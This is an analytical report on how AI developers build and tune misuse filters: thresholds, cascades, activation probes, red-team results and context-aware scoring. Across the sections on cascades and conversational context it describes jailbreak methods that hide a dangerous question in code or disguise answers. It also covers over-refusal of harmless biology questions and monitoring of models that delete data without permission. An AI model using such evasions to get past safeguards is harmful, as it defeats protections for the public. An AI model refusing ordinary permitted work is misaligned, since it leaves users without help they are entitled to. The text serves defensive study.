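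The operator has to estimate the detection rate from examples, and confirming a high rate takes many of them. Suppose the threshold sits just below the lowest score among n harmful examples. The chance that the filter will miss more than 1% of such requests is 0.99 to the power n, which drops below 5% at 299 examples. To be equally sure of missing no more than 0.1%, the operator needs 2,995. This rule doesn't limit false refusals, and a single harmless example mislabeled as harmful could pull the threshold close to zero.

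Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, can also take severity into account. The operator gives each missed example a loss between 0 and 1 according to how serious it is, and each flagged example a loss of 0. For every possible threshold, the operator calculates

(total loss on the examples + 1) ÷ (number of examples + 1)

and picks the highest threshold at which the result is no greater than the target. The added 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen request as a miss of the worst kind. With 999 harmful examples and a target of 0.01, the total loss can be at most 9, which allows nine misses of the worst kind or eighteen that are half as serious.

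The method guarantees that the expected loss on the next harmful request will be at most 0.01, however badly calibrated the classifier is. With a poor classifier, the threshold ends up very low and the filter refuses many requests. The guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a filter that exceeds this limit. With 99 examples and no misses allowed, the expected miss rate is 1%, but there is a 37% chance that the true rate is higher than that.

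The examples also have to be harmful. If the operator used ordinary traffic in which 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that flagged nothing would have an average loss of at most 0.0001 and easily meet the target.

Both the detection target and conformal risk control assume that future harmful requests will resemble the examples. This condition, called exchangeability, requires the examples and future requests to look as if they came from one source in random order. Attackers break it by dropping wordings that fail and looking for new ones. A change of language can break it too, as when harmful requests in Khmer or Yoruba score lower than the same requests in English. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers harmful requests as a whole, so a filter could meet a 1% target while missing most requests of one rare kind.

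A single threshold can't always meet both a detection target and a refusal target. In the invented test, catching 99% of harmful requests meant flagging 2% of harmless ones. With two thresholds, the operator can set the lower one from the detection target and the upper one from the refusal target. If the service refuses only requests scoring above 0.9 and reviews those scoring between 0.3 and 0.9, each day it automatically refuses about 500 harmless requests and sends about 199,500 harmless and 290 harmful ones to review. Whether it meets its detection target then depends on how many of those 290 the review catches.

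### The safety margin

In June 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5's safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks on purpose. It pictured requests on a line from benign to harmful, with the blocking boundary well inside the benign part, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get an answer.

The cost rule gives one reason for such a margin. Content that is "probably harmless" may still have a 1% chance of causing harm, and a 1% chance of catastrophe can outweigh an annoyance that is certain. The case for a margin is therefore stronger for more capable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the company chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the new model was more capable.

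The margin also protects against minor failures of the filter. Suppose a jailbreak lowers a request's log-odds by 3. A clearly harmful request that used to score 0.9 would then score about 0.31. A threshold of 0.5 would let it through, but a threshold of 0.1 would still catch it. A request that used to score 0.3 would drop to about 0.02 and get through even at the lower threshold, but it was probably harmless, so the attacker would gain little. A jailbreak that lowered the log-odds by 5 would take the harmful request down to 0.06 and defeat both thresholds.

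According to Anthropic, many jailbreaks are narrow, and some reach only requests inside the margin. Anthropic classes the bypass found by Amazon as one of these minor cases, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. More serious jailbreaks unlock one harmful behaviour, and the worst, called universal jailbreaks, unlock a whole class of them. A margin does little against a universal jailbreak. The seriousness of a bypass can be disputed. The US government applied export controls to Fable 5 after learning of the bypass that Anthropic considers minor.

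### Who bears the cost

One objection is that the safety margin burdens people doing legitimate work. A biology student may get a worse answer despite having done nothing wrong, while the benefit goes to the public at large. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the blocking of harmless questions became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

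Anthropic accepted that the filter would frustrate these users, but wrote in August that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access to Fable 5 by weeks or months. The retuned biology filter arrived 59 days after the launch, which fits that estimate.

The reply is strong if the alternative was delay. Had Anthropic waited, the student would have used an older model for everything. With the broad filter, the student got the older model for biology and Fable 5 for other subjects, so nobody lost anything they would otherwise have had. This holds only if the older model answers the blocked questions. In a test of Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* recorded an error message for each blocked question and no answer from the older model.

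Anthropic could also have launched on time with a narrower filter, so comparing its filter with a delayed launch doesn't justify the filter's breadth. To justify that, the company has to rely on the size of the danger. Anthropic says its tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help that they could not find elsewhere. The right threshold depends on how large that help would be, which outsiders can't easily check.

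The argument based on delay also weakens with time. In August, Anthropic still considered Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and in November Pogorelec reported that Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical research organisations could by then apply for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards. Researchers without that access had been waiting five months.

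False refusals lose a developer customers, while most of the damage from harmful content the filter misses would fall on other people. Commercial incentives alone would therefore favour a loose filter, which makes a wide safety margin harder to explain as self-interest.

### Retuning Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons on its earlier models. For Fable 5, the company was no longer certain this was enough, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Anthropic asked models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, beat specialised protein models without having been trained for the task. The skill helps researchers who use harmless viruses to deliver gene therapy, but it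 could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

Classifiers have trouble separating such uses because the work can be the same. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Because it had no filter that could reliably tell such uses apart, the company blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5 at launch and sent them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

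A small outside test shows how broad the filter was. The tester gave Fable 5 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic benchmark, 15 from each of eight subjects. All of them were harmless, and Opus 4.8 answered every one. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports these results:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
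| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

The blocked questions included one on natural selection in giraffes. The filter blocked more questions on school biology than on virology, a subject much closer to the danger. With 15 questions in each group, a gap that large could arise by chance about one time in ten. If the gap is real, raising the threshold would have been a poor remedy, because it would have let some virology questions through before any of the school biology ones.

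In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier after rewriting its constitution, the set of rules for what to block and what to allow. The new version spelled out the harmless uses in detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then used the rules to produce new training data. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now usually get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, which by then was Opus 5.

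Anthropic found in testing that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. The effect on total fallbacks depends on the share that biology caused. If biology caused 20% of a product's fallbacks, an 85% cut would reduce the total by only 17%, and many users might not notice.

Anthropic has described the 85% reduction in two ways. Its August announcement applies the figure to all biology-related fallbacks, while *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Under the second, narrower description, a filter could block 85% fewer school questions and just as many questions from working scientists, so researchers may not see the same improvement as students.

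Biology blocks fell again in November. Pogorelec reports about 40% fewer with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Fable 5.1 had the same biology safeguards as the updated Fable 5, so the two reductions can be combined. Of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch, about 15 would have remained after August and 9 after November. This assumes that users kept asking the same mix of questions. They may not have, because people who expect a refusal stop asking and may return once the filter loosens.

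### Threshold, classifier or policy

A filter may block fewer requests because its threshold was raised, its classifier improved or its policy narrowed. Of these changes, only raising the threshold can't improve detection, and at best it leaves detection unchanged. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 biology requests a day, 20 of them harmful, and a change cuts the total to 150. The new total doesn't show how many of the 20 harmful requests would still be blocked.

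- If the operator raised the threshold, the 150 might include 14 of the harmful requests, and the other six now get an answer.
- If the operator trained a better classifier, the 150 could still include all 20.
- If the operator changed the policy so that it no longer covers school biology, the 150 could again include all 20. But the operator has also changed the definition of a mistake. If the new policy leaves out something dangerous, the operator's own statistics won't count it as a missed harm.

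Blocks by Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter fell by 60%, which Anthropic attributes partly to a policy change that lets users look for software flaws.

The August biology update combined at least two of these changes. Anthropic rewrote the rules, which changed the policy at least for everyday questions it had blocked on purpose. It also retrained the classifier, which it says improved at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. The company's diagram shows the boundary moving towards the harmful end, which would also happen if Anthropic had only raised the threshold. The published figures aren't enough to tell how much each change contributed.

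To find out, an outsider would need the share of harmful requests that the filter caught before and after, which Anthropic has not published. In its August announcement, the company says only that it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. For Fable 5.2, it says the safeguards are as robust as before. The table of contents of the *System Card* for Fable 5.1 lists tests of how well the cybersecurity safeguards cover harms and resist attack, but no such tests for biology.

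A developer may have good reason to keep a classifier's miss rate secret, since attackers could use it to estimate how many attempts they need. But Anthropic published the rate at which its new cybersecurity classifier blocks Amazon's technique. For biology, public sources report a large fall in blocks, most of it probably from fewer false refusals, but no figure for missed harms.

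## Checking in stages: a cheap screen, then a stronger check

A cascade runs a compute-intensive classifier only on the exchanges that a lighter one has flagged. Anthropic and OpenAI protect their most capable models this way, and Google DeepMind has tested a similar design for Gemini.

### One exchange in a two-stage cascade

Suppose a chemistry student asks a chatbot how nerve agents affect the body. A small classifier scores the question at 0.3, above its threshold of 0.1, so the system passes the exchange to a larger classifier, which reads the question together with the answer as the model writes it. The larger classifier scores the exchange at 0.2, below its own threshold of 0.6, and the student gets the answer without noticing either check. A question about baking bread might score 0.001 at the first stage, so the larger classifier wouldn't check it.

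Only the second classifier can refuse an exchange. A low threshold on the first classifier therefore adds computation, because more exchanges go to the second, but the cascade never refuses more harmless exchanges than the second classifier would if it checked everything.

If the first stage costs c1 per exchange, the second costs c2, and the first passes on a share q of the traffic, the average cost per exchange is

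c1 + q × c2

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's successor to the filters that Sharma and colleagues tested in 2025. In its first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage's compute per exchange, c2, is set to 1, the total is 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433. The first stage accounts for 0.333 ÷ 0.433, or 77%, of that total, the same share the team reports.

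Flagging more traffic adds fairly little compute in such a system. Passing on 20% of traffic instead of 10% would raise total compute by only 23%. Halving the compute used by the first stage would cut the total by 38%.

### How misses combine

The second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so it can't catch a harmful exchange that the first stage misses. Suppose the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges, and the second would flag 95% if it checked them all. If their misses are independent, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. At best, the second stage would also have missed everything the first stage misses, and the cascade catches 95%. Improving the second stage can't raise the total above 98%.

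False refusals combine in the same way, but here the effect benefits the operator. Suppose the first stage flags 10% of harmless exchanges and the second stage alone would refuse 0.1% of them. If the two stages made mistakes independently, the false refusal rate would be 0.01%. In practice, both classifiers often flag the same harmless questions because they look dangerous, so the rate will probably be closer to 0.1%.

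A narrow first stage can miss cases. In 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cybersecurity incidents involving its models, and the initial search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then ran a much wider search. A first scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The wider search found all four incidents again.

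Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold for the first stage of their cascade so that it flagged the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier adversarial testing. They set the second threshold so that the second stage alone would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations.

### Where the 5.4-fold saving came from

The team started from a single exchange classifier, which judges an answer together with the request that led to it. It resisted attacks better than separate input and output filters but used 50% more compute. The two-stage cascade cut that classifier's compute use by a factor of 5.4.

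Much of the saving in compute came from using a newer model rather than from having two stages. The team built the second-stage classifier on Claude Haiku 4.5, and this change alone cut its compute to a third of what the previous classifier used. The cascade itself therefore accounts for a factor of about 1.8. The compute formula predicts 2.3 (1 ÷ 0.433), and rounding in the published figures may explain part of the gap.

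### Probes

Because the first stage accounted for most of the remaining computation, the team looked for a version that needed less. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score with the sigmoid function. The protected model already computes these activations, so the weighted sum is the only extra work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

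The probe has to score an answer token by token as it appears, but the training labels describe whole exchanges. Two answers might share a harmless opening paragraph, after which only one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for that paragraph towards 0.5, since half the examples that begin that way carry the label "harmful". The team changed the training in two ways:

- **Smoothing:** They averaged the probe's logits over a window of 16 tokens. If 15 tokens have a logit of −2 and one jumps to 8, the average is about −1.4, which gives a score of 0.2. Without smoothing, the one unusual token would score above 0.999 and could stop a harmless answer.
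- **Weighting:** They made each position count towards the training error in proportion to the exponential of its smoothed logit. A passage with a logit of 2 gets about 150 times the weight of one with a logit of −3. The probe can therefore score the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless at almost no penalty. In a harmless answer, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training strongly discourages it.

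The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons. Each of the two changes reduced the share of attacks that got through, and combining them reduced it most. A probe that read every layer of the model let through about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. In live use, a running average replaces the 16-token window because the average requires storing only one number.

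### Why combine a probe with a separate classifier

The probe stopped almost as many attacks as the classifier built on Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. A filter that relied on the probe alone would therefore refuse more questions from chemists and biologists.

A probe and a separate classifier also tend to make different mistakes. When the team ranked jailbreak attempts by score, the Haiku classifier's ranking agreed less with the probe's than with that of a smaller language-model classifier. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's therefore corrected more errors than averaging the scores of the two language-model classifiers. The team chose the weights for each average on the same data it used to measure the results, which slightly overstates the benefit of combining them, but equal weights did nearly as well.

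In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes on those that score above a threshold. The second classifier then scores the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe's logit is 2 (a score of 0.88) and the classifier's is −3 (a score of 0.05). The final logit is −0.25, a score of 0.44, so the classifier's low score outweighs the probe's high one.

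The probe sent about 5.5% of live traffic on to the stronger check. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives a total of about 0.055, one-eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.433. The team reports the same eightfold saving, and about a 40-fold saving over the single exchange classifier.

### Results from adversarial testing

Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each version of the filter, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The team counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack method got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The table also gives the share of live traffic each system refused and its compute use relative to Anthropic's rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

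| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found only one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions.

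The evidence that computing costs fell about 40-fold is much stronger than the evidence that resistance to attack improved. The final system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per attempt, but the counts are too small to show that it is the most robust. If it were exactly as robust as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would turn up one vulnerability or none about half the time. Even at the rate for the rebuilt 2025 design, this would happen about 12% of the time. The rewards and half of the questions also changed between campaigns. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

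### Why 0.38% and 0.05% are not comparable

The final system's refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores live traffic without affecting what users see. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues set this against the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, which suggests that refusals fell by almost 90%. But the two studies measured different things:

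- The 2025 figure counts only the refusals that the classifiers added to the model's own. The 2026 figure is the share of queries that the filter flagged, including any that the model would have refused anyway.
- The 2025 figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. The 2026 figure comes from a month of traffic and counts queries, of which a conversation may contain many.
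- The 2025 filter covered only chemical weapons, while the 2026 filter also covers biological, radiological and nuclear ones. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to this wider set of weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. An earlier prototype had refused about 44%.

The rebuilt 2025 design is a better baseline because the same team measured its refusals on live traffic. It refused 0.073% of that traffic, so the final system refuses about a third less. The two-stage cascade without a probe refused even less, at 0.036%. These figures also come from different periods and models, but they suggest that probes and cascades, whose main benefit was using less compute, explain little of the apparent fall from 0.38%.

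All these rates include correct refusals. On the hypothetical service with 10 million exchanges a day, 1,000 of them harmful, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals, at least 4,000 of them false.

### OpenAI's screen by topic

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-stage system that scans users' messages, the model's calls to outside tools and its final answers. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology, rather than whether it is harmful. If the topic is biology, a reasoning model determines which category of biological threat the content belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it.

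When the first stage screens for topic instead of harm, a student's biology homework gets the same second check as a request for help with a pathogen. The second stage then has to check more conversations and make all the difficult distinctions. But the first stage has an easier task, because a conversation's topic is usually clearer than its purpose.

In OpenAI's tests, the topic classifier caught 96% of biology conversations, and 74% of what it flagged was about biology. The reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 65% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so its error rates on ordinary traffic may be very different. If both detection rates held for the same harmful exchanges and the misses were independent, the two stages together would catch about 80% of those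 exchanges. OpenAI favoured recall over precision and acknowledged that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes added classifiers that read activations, as Anthropic's probes do, for the two larger of its three models. Some serve as a second topic screen alongside the older one, and a flag from either screen sends the conversation to the reasoning model. A harmful exchange therefore gets past the first stage only if both screens miss it. If each screen independently missed 4% of harmful exchanges, 0.16% would get past both.

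For higher-risk uses, an activation classifier also monitors the model as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops showing new text while a separate check runs. The text resumes if the check finds nothing harmful, so a false alarm causes a pause for the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same process for the more capable model that followed in September.

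For GPT-5.6, OpenAI published the share of high-risk test examples that the whole cascade caught:

| Domain | From the prompt | From the model's output | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

If "overall" means that at least one check caught the example, the overall rates would have been about 99% for biology and 95% for cybersecurity had the two checks missed examples independently. The actual cybersecurity rate is far below 95% and barely above the rate for outputs alone. The two checks apparently miss many of the same examples, so a second check with the same kind of monitor adds little in cybersecurity.

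The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing it had completed by launch, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and verdicts, which real attackers can't see. OpenAI worked to fix those jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

### Probes on Claude Opus 5 and Gemini

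Anthropic screens requests to Claude Opus 5 for cybersecurity risks in two stages. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, a probe reads the model's activations on every request, and a second model judges the input and output of anything the probe flags. Exchanges that the system treats as cybersecurity risks go to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Users can scan source code for flaws, but requests to write exploits trigger this fallback. The fallback occurs less often on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's filters also trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

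Google DeepMind's tests show in more detail what a probe gets wrong. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared the probes with language models prompted to classify the same requests. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier.

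| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another AI model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

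Kramár and colleagues combined all their tests into one weighted error rate, which was 2.6% for the probe and 2.0% for Flash. These rates look low beside most of the others in the table because of the weights. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question only 2. The researchers reason that attacks are very rare and that occasionally flagging a harmless security question is acceptable. A classifier can therefore score well even if it frequently flags the work of security professionals.

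The probe and Flash have different strengths, so the team combined them in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to Flash, a language model, for review. Unlike Anthropic's second stage, Flash does not review requests that the probe scores very high, so any harmless ones among them stay flagged.

When the probe passed about 8% of requests to Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide and overlapped. Passing more requests to Flash than the best setting did made the results worse. The team also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. By the cost formula, a cascade with a nearly free probe that passes on 8% of requests would cost about one-twelfth as much as Flash, so the one-fiftieth figure probably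 comes from a setting that passes on closer to 2%.

Some probes failed almost completely on long prompts. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole text missed 99% of attack requests in prompts that could run to about a million tokens, because the scores from harmless text outweighed those from the attack. The selected probe, which averages scores over windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest result, missed only 3%, even though it was trained only on short prompts. Training another type of probe on long texts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

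Google DeepMind used these findings to put probes into the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues caution that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

### People as the last stage

Human reviewers can handle only a tiny share of the traffic. Suppose each review takes five minutes. On the service with 10 million exchanges a day, a probe that sent 5.5% of them to reviewers would create about 46,000 hours of work every day. Reviewing the 0.05% that the whole cascade flags would take about 420 hours, a day's work for about 50 people. Even with that many reviewers, users would have to wait for one to become free.

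Social platforms had to choose which items to send to moderators before chatbot developers faced the same problem. In 2021, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues compared ways of making that choice for comments in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*. Sending the comments that the model was least sure about gave better results than the common practice of sending those with the highest toxicity scores. Moderators are much more likely to correct the model on a comment scored near 0.5 than on one scored at 0.99, where they usually agree with it.

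This approach works only if the model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes, and Hu's tests showed that some models are much better at this than others. The approach also ignores severity, which Facebook's review queue took into account.

Human reviewers at AI developers mostly check accounts after the fact. For GPT-5, OpenAI combined automated scans with review by experts in biological threats to find and ban people trying to create a biological weapon. For GPT-5.6, accounts that reach set risk levels may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one.

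Reviewing accounts can partly make up for what the cascade misses, because attackers rarely succeed on the first attempt. In one test of GPT-5, the system blocked people trying to break its safeguards about once every four messages. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got past every layer, but OpenAI says developing it would have set off numerous flags and eventually led to a ban. The threat of a ban deters an attacker who works from one account, but is less useful against someone who spreads the attempts over several accounts or copies a method that already works.

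OpenAI lets users act as reviewers for a different risk, that the model exceeds its instructions, for example by deleting data without permission. GPT-6 Astra has a monitor that looks for signs of this and can pause the conversation. In some products, the user then reads an explanation and decides whether it is safe to resume. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the pause, because the monitor runs while the model is working. Users have good reason to judge carefully, since the data at risk is often their own. A filter against misuse can't rely on the user's judgement, because the user may be the attacker.

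## How context changes the level of scrutiny

Context is everything a filter can use besides the wording of a request, such as the rest of the conversation, the user's age or profession, the product the request comes through, and current events. It can change how likely the request is to be harmful or how serious a mistake would be.

### Context as a prior

Before a classifier reads a request, the best estimate of its chance of being harmful is the base rate for requests in that setting. Statisticians call this estimate the prior. Bayes' rule combines it with the evidence:

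posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a request's wording has a likelihood ratio of 50, so it is 50 times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones.

- If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. The posterior odds are 50 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.5%.
- If 1 request in 100 is harmful, the prior odds are 1 to 99. The posterior odds are 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%.

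The same words might pass unchecked in the first setting and deserve a second check in the other.

Lowering a threshold has the same effect as raising the prior. Suppose an operator reviews any request with more than a 10% chance of harm, using a classifier calibrated for the first setting. If the odds of harm are 101 times as high in the second setting and the operator doesn't correct the scores, keeping the same rule means lowering the threshold from 0.1 to about 0.001. An operator who makes that change and still claims to review only requests with more than a 10% chance of harm is assuming that harm is about 100 times as common as in the first setting.

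The likelihood ratio can also change with the setting. The word "exploit" is strong evidence of harm on a cooking site but weak evidence on a security training platform, where most harmless requests also use it. If the ratio falls from 50 to 2 on the training platform, a prior of 1 in 100 gives a 2% chance of harm. An operator who raised the prior to 1 in 100 but kept the ratio at 50 would estimate the chance at 34%.

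Context can also change how much harm an error does. A request for a gory story is no more likely to be malicious when a child sends it, but answering it may do more harm, which justifies a lower threshold under the cost rule.

### The rest of the conversation

The filters that Anthropic tested in 2025 checked requests and answers separately, and Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways attackers exploited this. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker cuts a dangerous question into pieces, hides them in harmless text such as a long computer program, and asks the model to reassemble the question and answer it. In an obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". An output classifier that checks the answer without the request may misclassify it as a recipe.

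Such disguises make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The gap between the two worried the team because it suggested attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

An exchange classifier first scores the request by itself. Then, as the model writes, it scores each new batch of tokens together with the request and the answer so far. An answer about flavourings looks suspicious if the user asked the model to rename chemicals, and a hidden question becomes easier to spot once the model starts to reassemble it.

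In Anthropic's adversarial testing, attackers found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier and 13 in 695,000 queries to separate input and output filters, so the exchange classifier's rate per query was about half as high. The team had set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, so a stricter threshold does not explain the difference. Attackers took 100 hours to find the one universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier, compared with an average of 27 hours for each of the four against the separate filters.

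The difference could be due to chance. At the older design's rate, 226,000 queries would reveal about four vulnerabilities on average, but would reveal two or fewer about one time in five. The older output classifier was also a smaller model than the exchange classifier, so some of the improvement may come from using a stronger model rather than from the change in context.

An attacker can also spread a project over many conversations that look harmless one at a time. OpenAI expects that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and it runs automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. In principle, weak evidence adds up quickly. If each of ten requests is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user, and each is independent evidence, the ten together are 1,024 (2^10) times as likely to come from an attacker. That raises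 a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 that the user is an attacker to about 9%.

A user's requests are rarely independent. A virologist who asks one question about a virus will probably ask nine more, and the later questions add little evidence about intent. A system that multiplied the likelihood ratios for each request would first flag the scientists who ask the most questions.

OpenAI graduates its response to a suspicious account. It may monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, withdraw the most advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, or ban the user. The company calls account-level enforcement a coarse tool and accepts that it may flag some valuable defensive work. Businesses that build products on its models can attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so OpenAI can act against one person without cutting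 off the business's other users.

A developer must store conversations to look for patterns across them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists a mandatory 30-day retention period for all traffic to both models, and warns that safety monitoring is now close to "potential government visibility".

### How often context changes a label

Most measurements of context's effect come from research on insults and hate speech. A comment like "Great argument!" may be praise or sarcasm, depending on what it answers. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues had two groups judge the same 250 random Wikipedia comments. One group saw each comment alone, and the other also saw the discussion's title and the preceding comment. The groups disagreed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine seemed toxic only with context and four only without it.

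In a larger study, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) collected new labels, with context shown, for 10,000 comments that other people had already labelled without it. The label changed for 5.3% of them, a rate similar to the smaller study's, but context usually made a comment seem less toxic, not more. "Keep the hell out", for example, is harmless as a reply to a question about a film title. Some labels may have changed because the annotators were different, not because they saw the context.

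Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, tried to separate the two causes. They re-examined about 8,000 tweets that the same pool of annotators had labelled twice, first alone and then with earlier tweets. The label changed for 12% of the tweets, and four-fifths of those changes were from toxic to non-toxic. One of the researchers read every changed case and judged that context was the reason in 55%, while the rest were annotators' mistakes or tweets that were unclear with or without context. By that count, context changed the label for 6.6% of all the tweets, close to the rate in the other two studies.

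Context changes people's judgments much more often when a comment is doubtful. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, used a list of hate words to find 6,846 Reddit replies, and asked people whether each reply was hate, a challenge to hate, or neutral. Their breakdown implies that about 38% of labels changed when people saw the preceding comment. Without that context, people recognised only 26% of the replies that challenged hate, and mistook 19% for hate. A filter that reads each comment alone may therefore remove replies that object to abuse.

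| Study | Comments | Labels that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | Random, from Wikipedia | 5.2% |
| Xenos and colleagues | Random, from an existing collection | 5.3% |
| Anuchitanukul and colleagues | Tweets with at least one earlier tweet | 12% (6.6% because of context) |
| Yu and colleagues | Reddit threads containing hate words | About 38% |

A graduated filter should probably leave most context to the second check, because few comments in ordinary traffic need it, while many of those in the review band may. Xenos and colleagues found that showing the preceding comment to Perspective, a toxicity classifier, clearly reduced its errors only on comments that people had judged differently in context, with no visible benefit across the whole collection. They also trained a model to predict from the comment alone whether it depends on context, and it reached an area under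 the ROC curve of 0.80. A graduated filter could use such a model to decide when to fetch the rest of the conversation.

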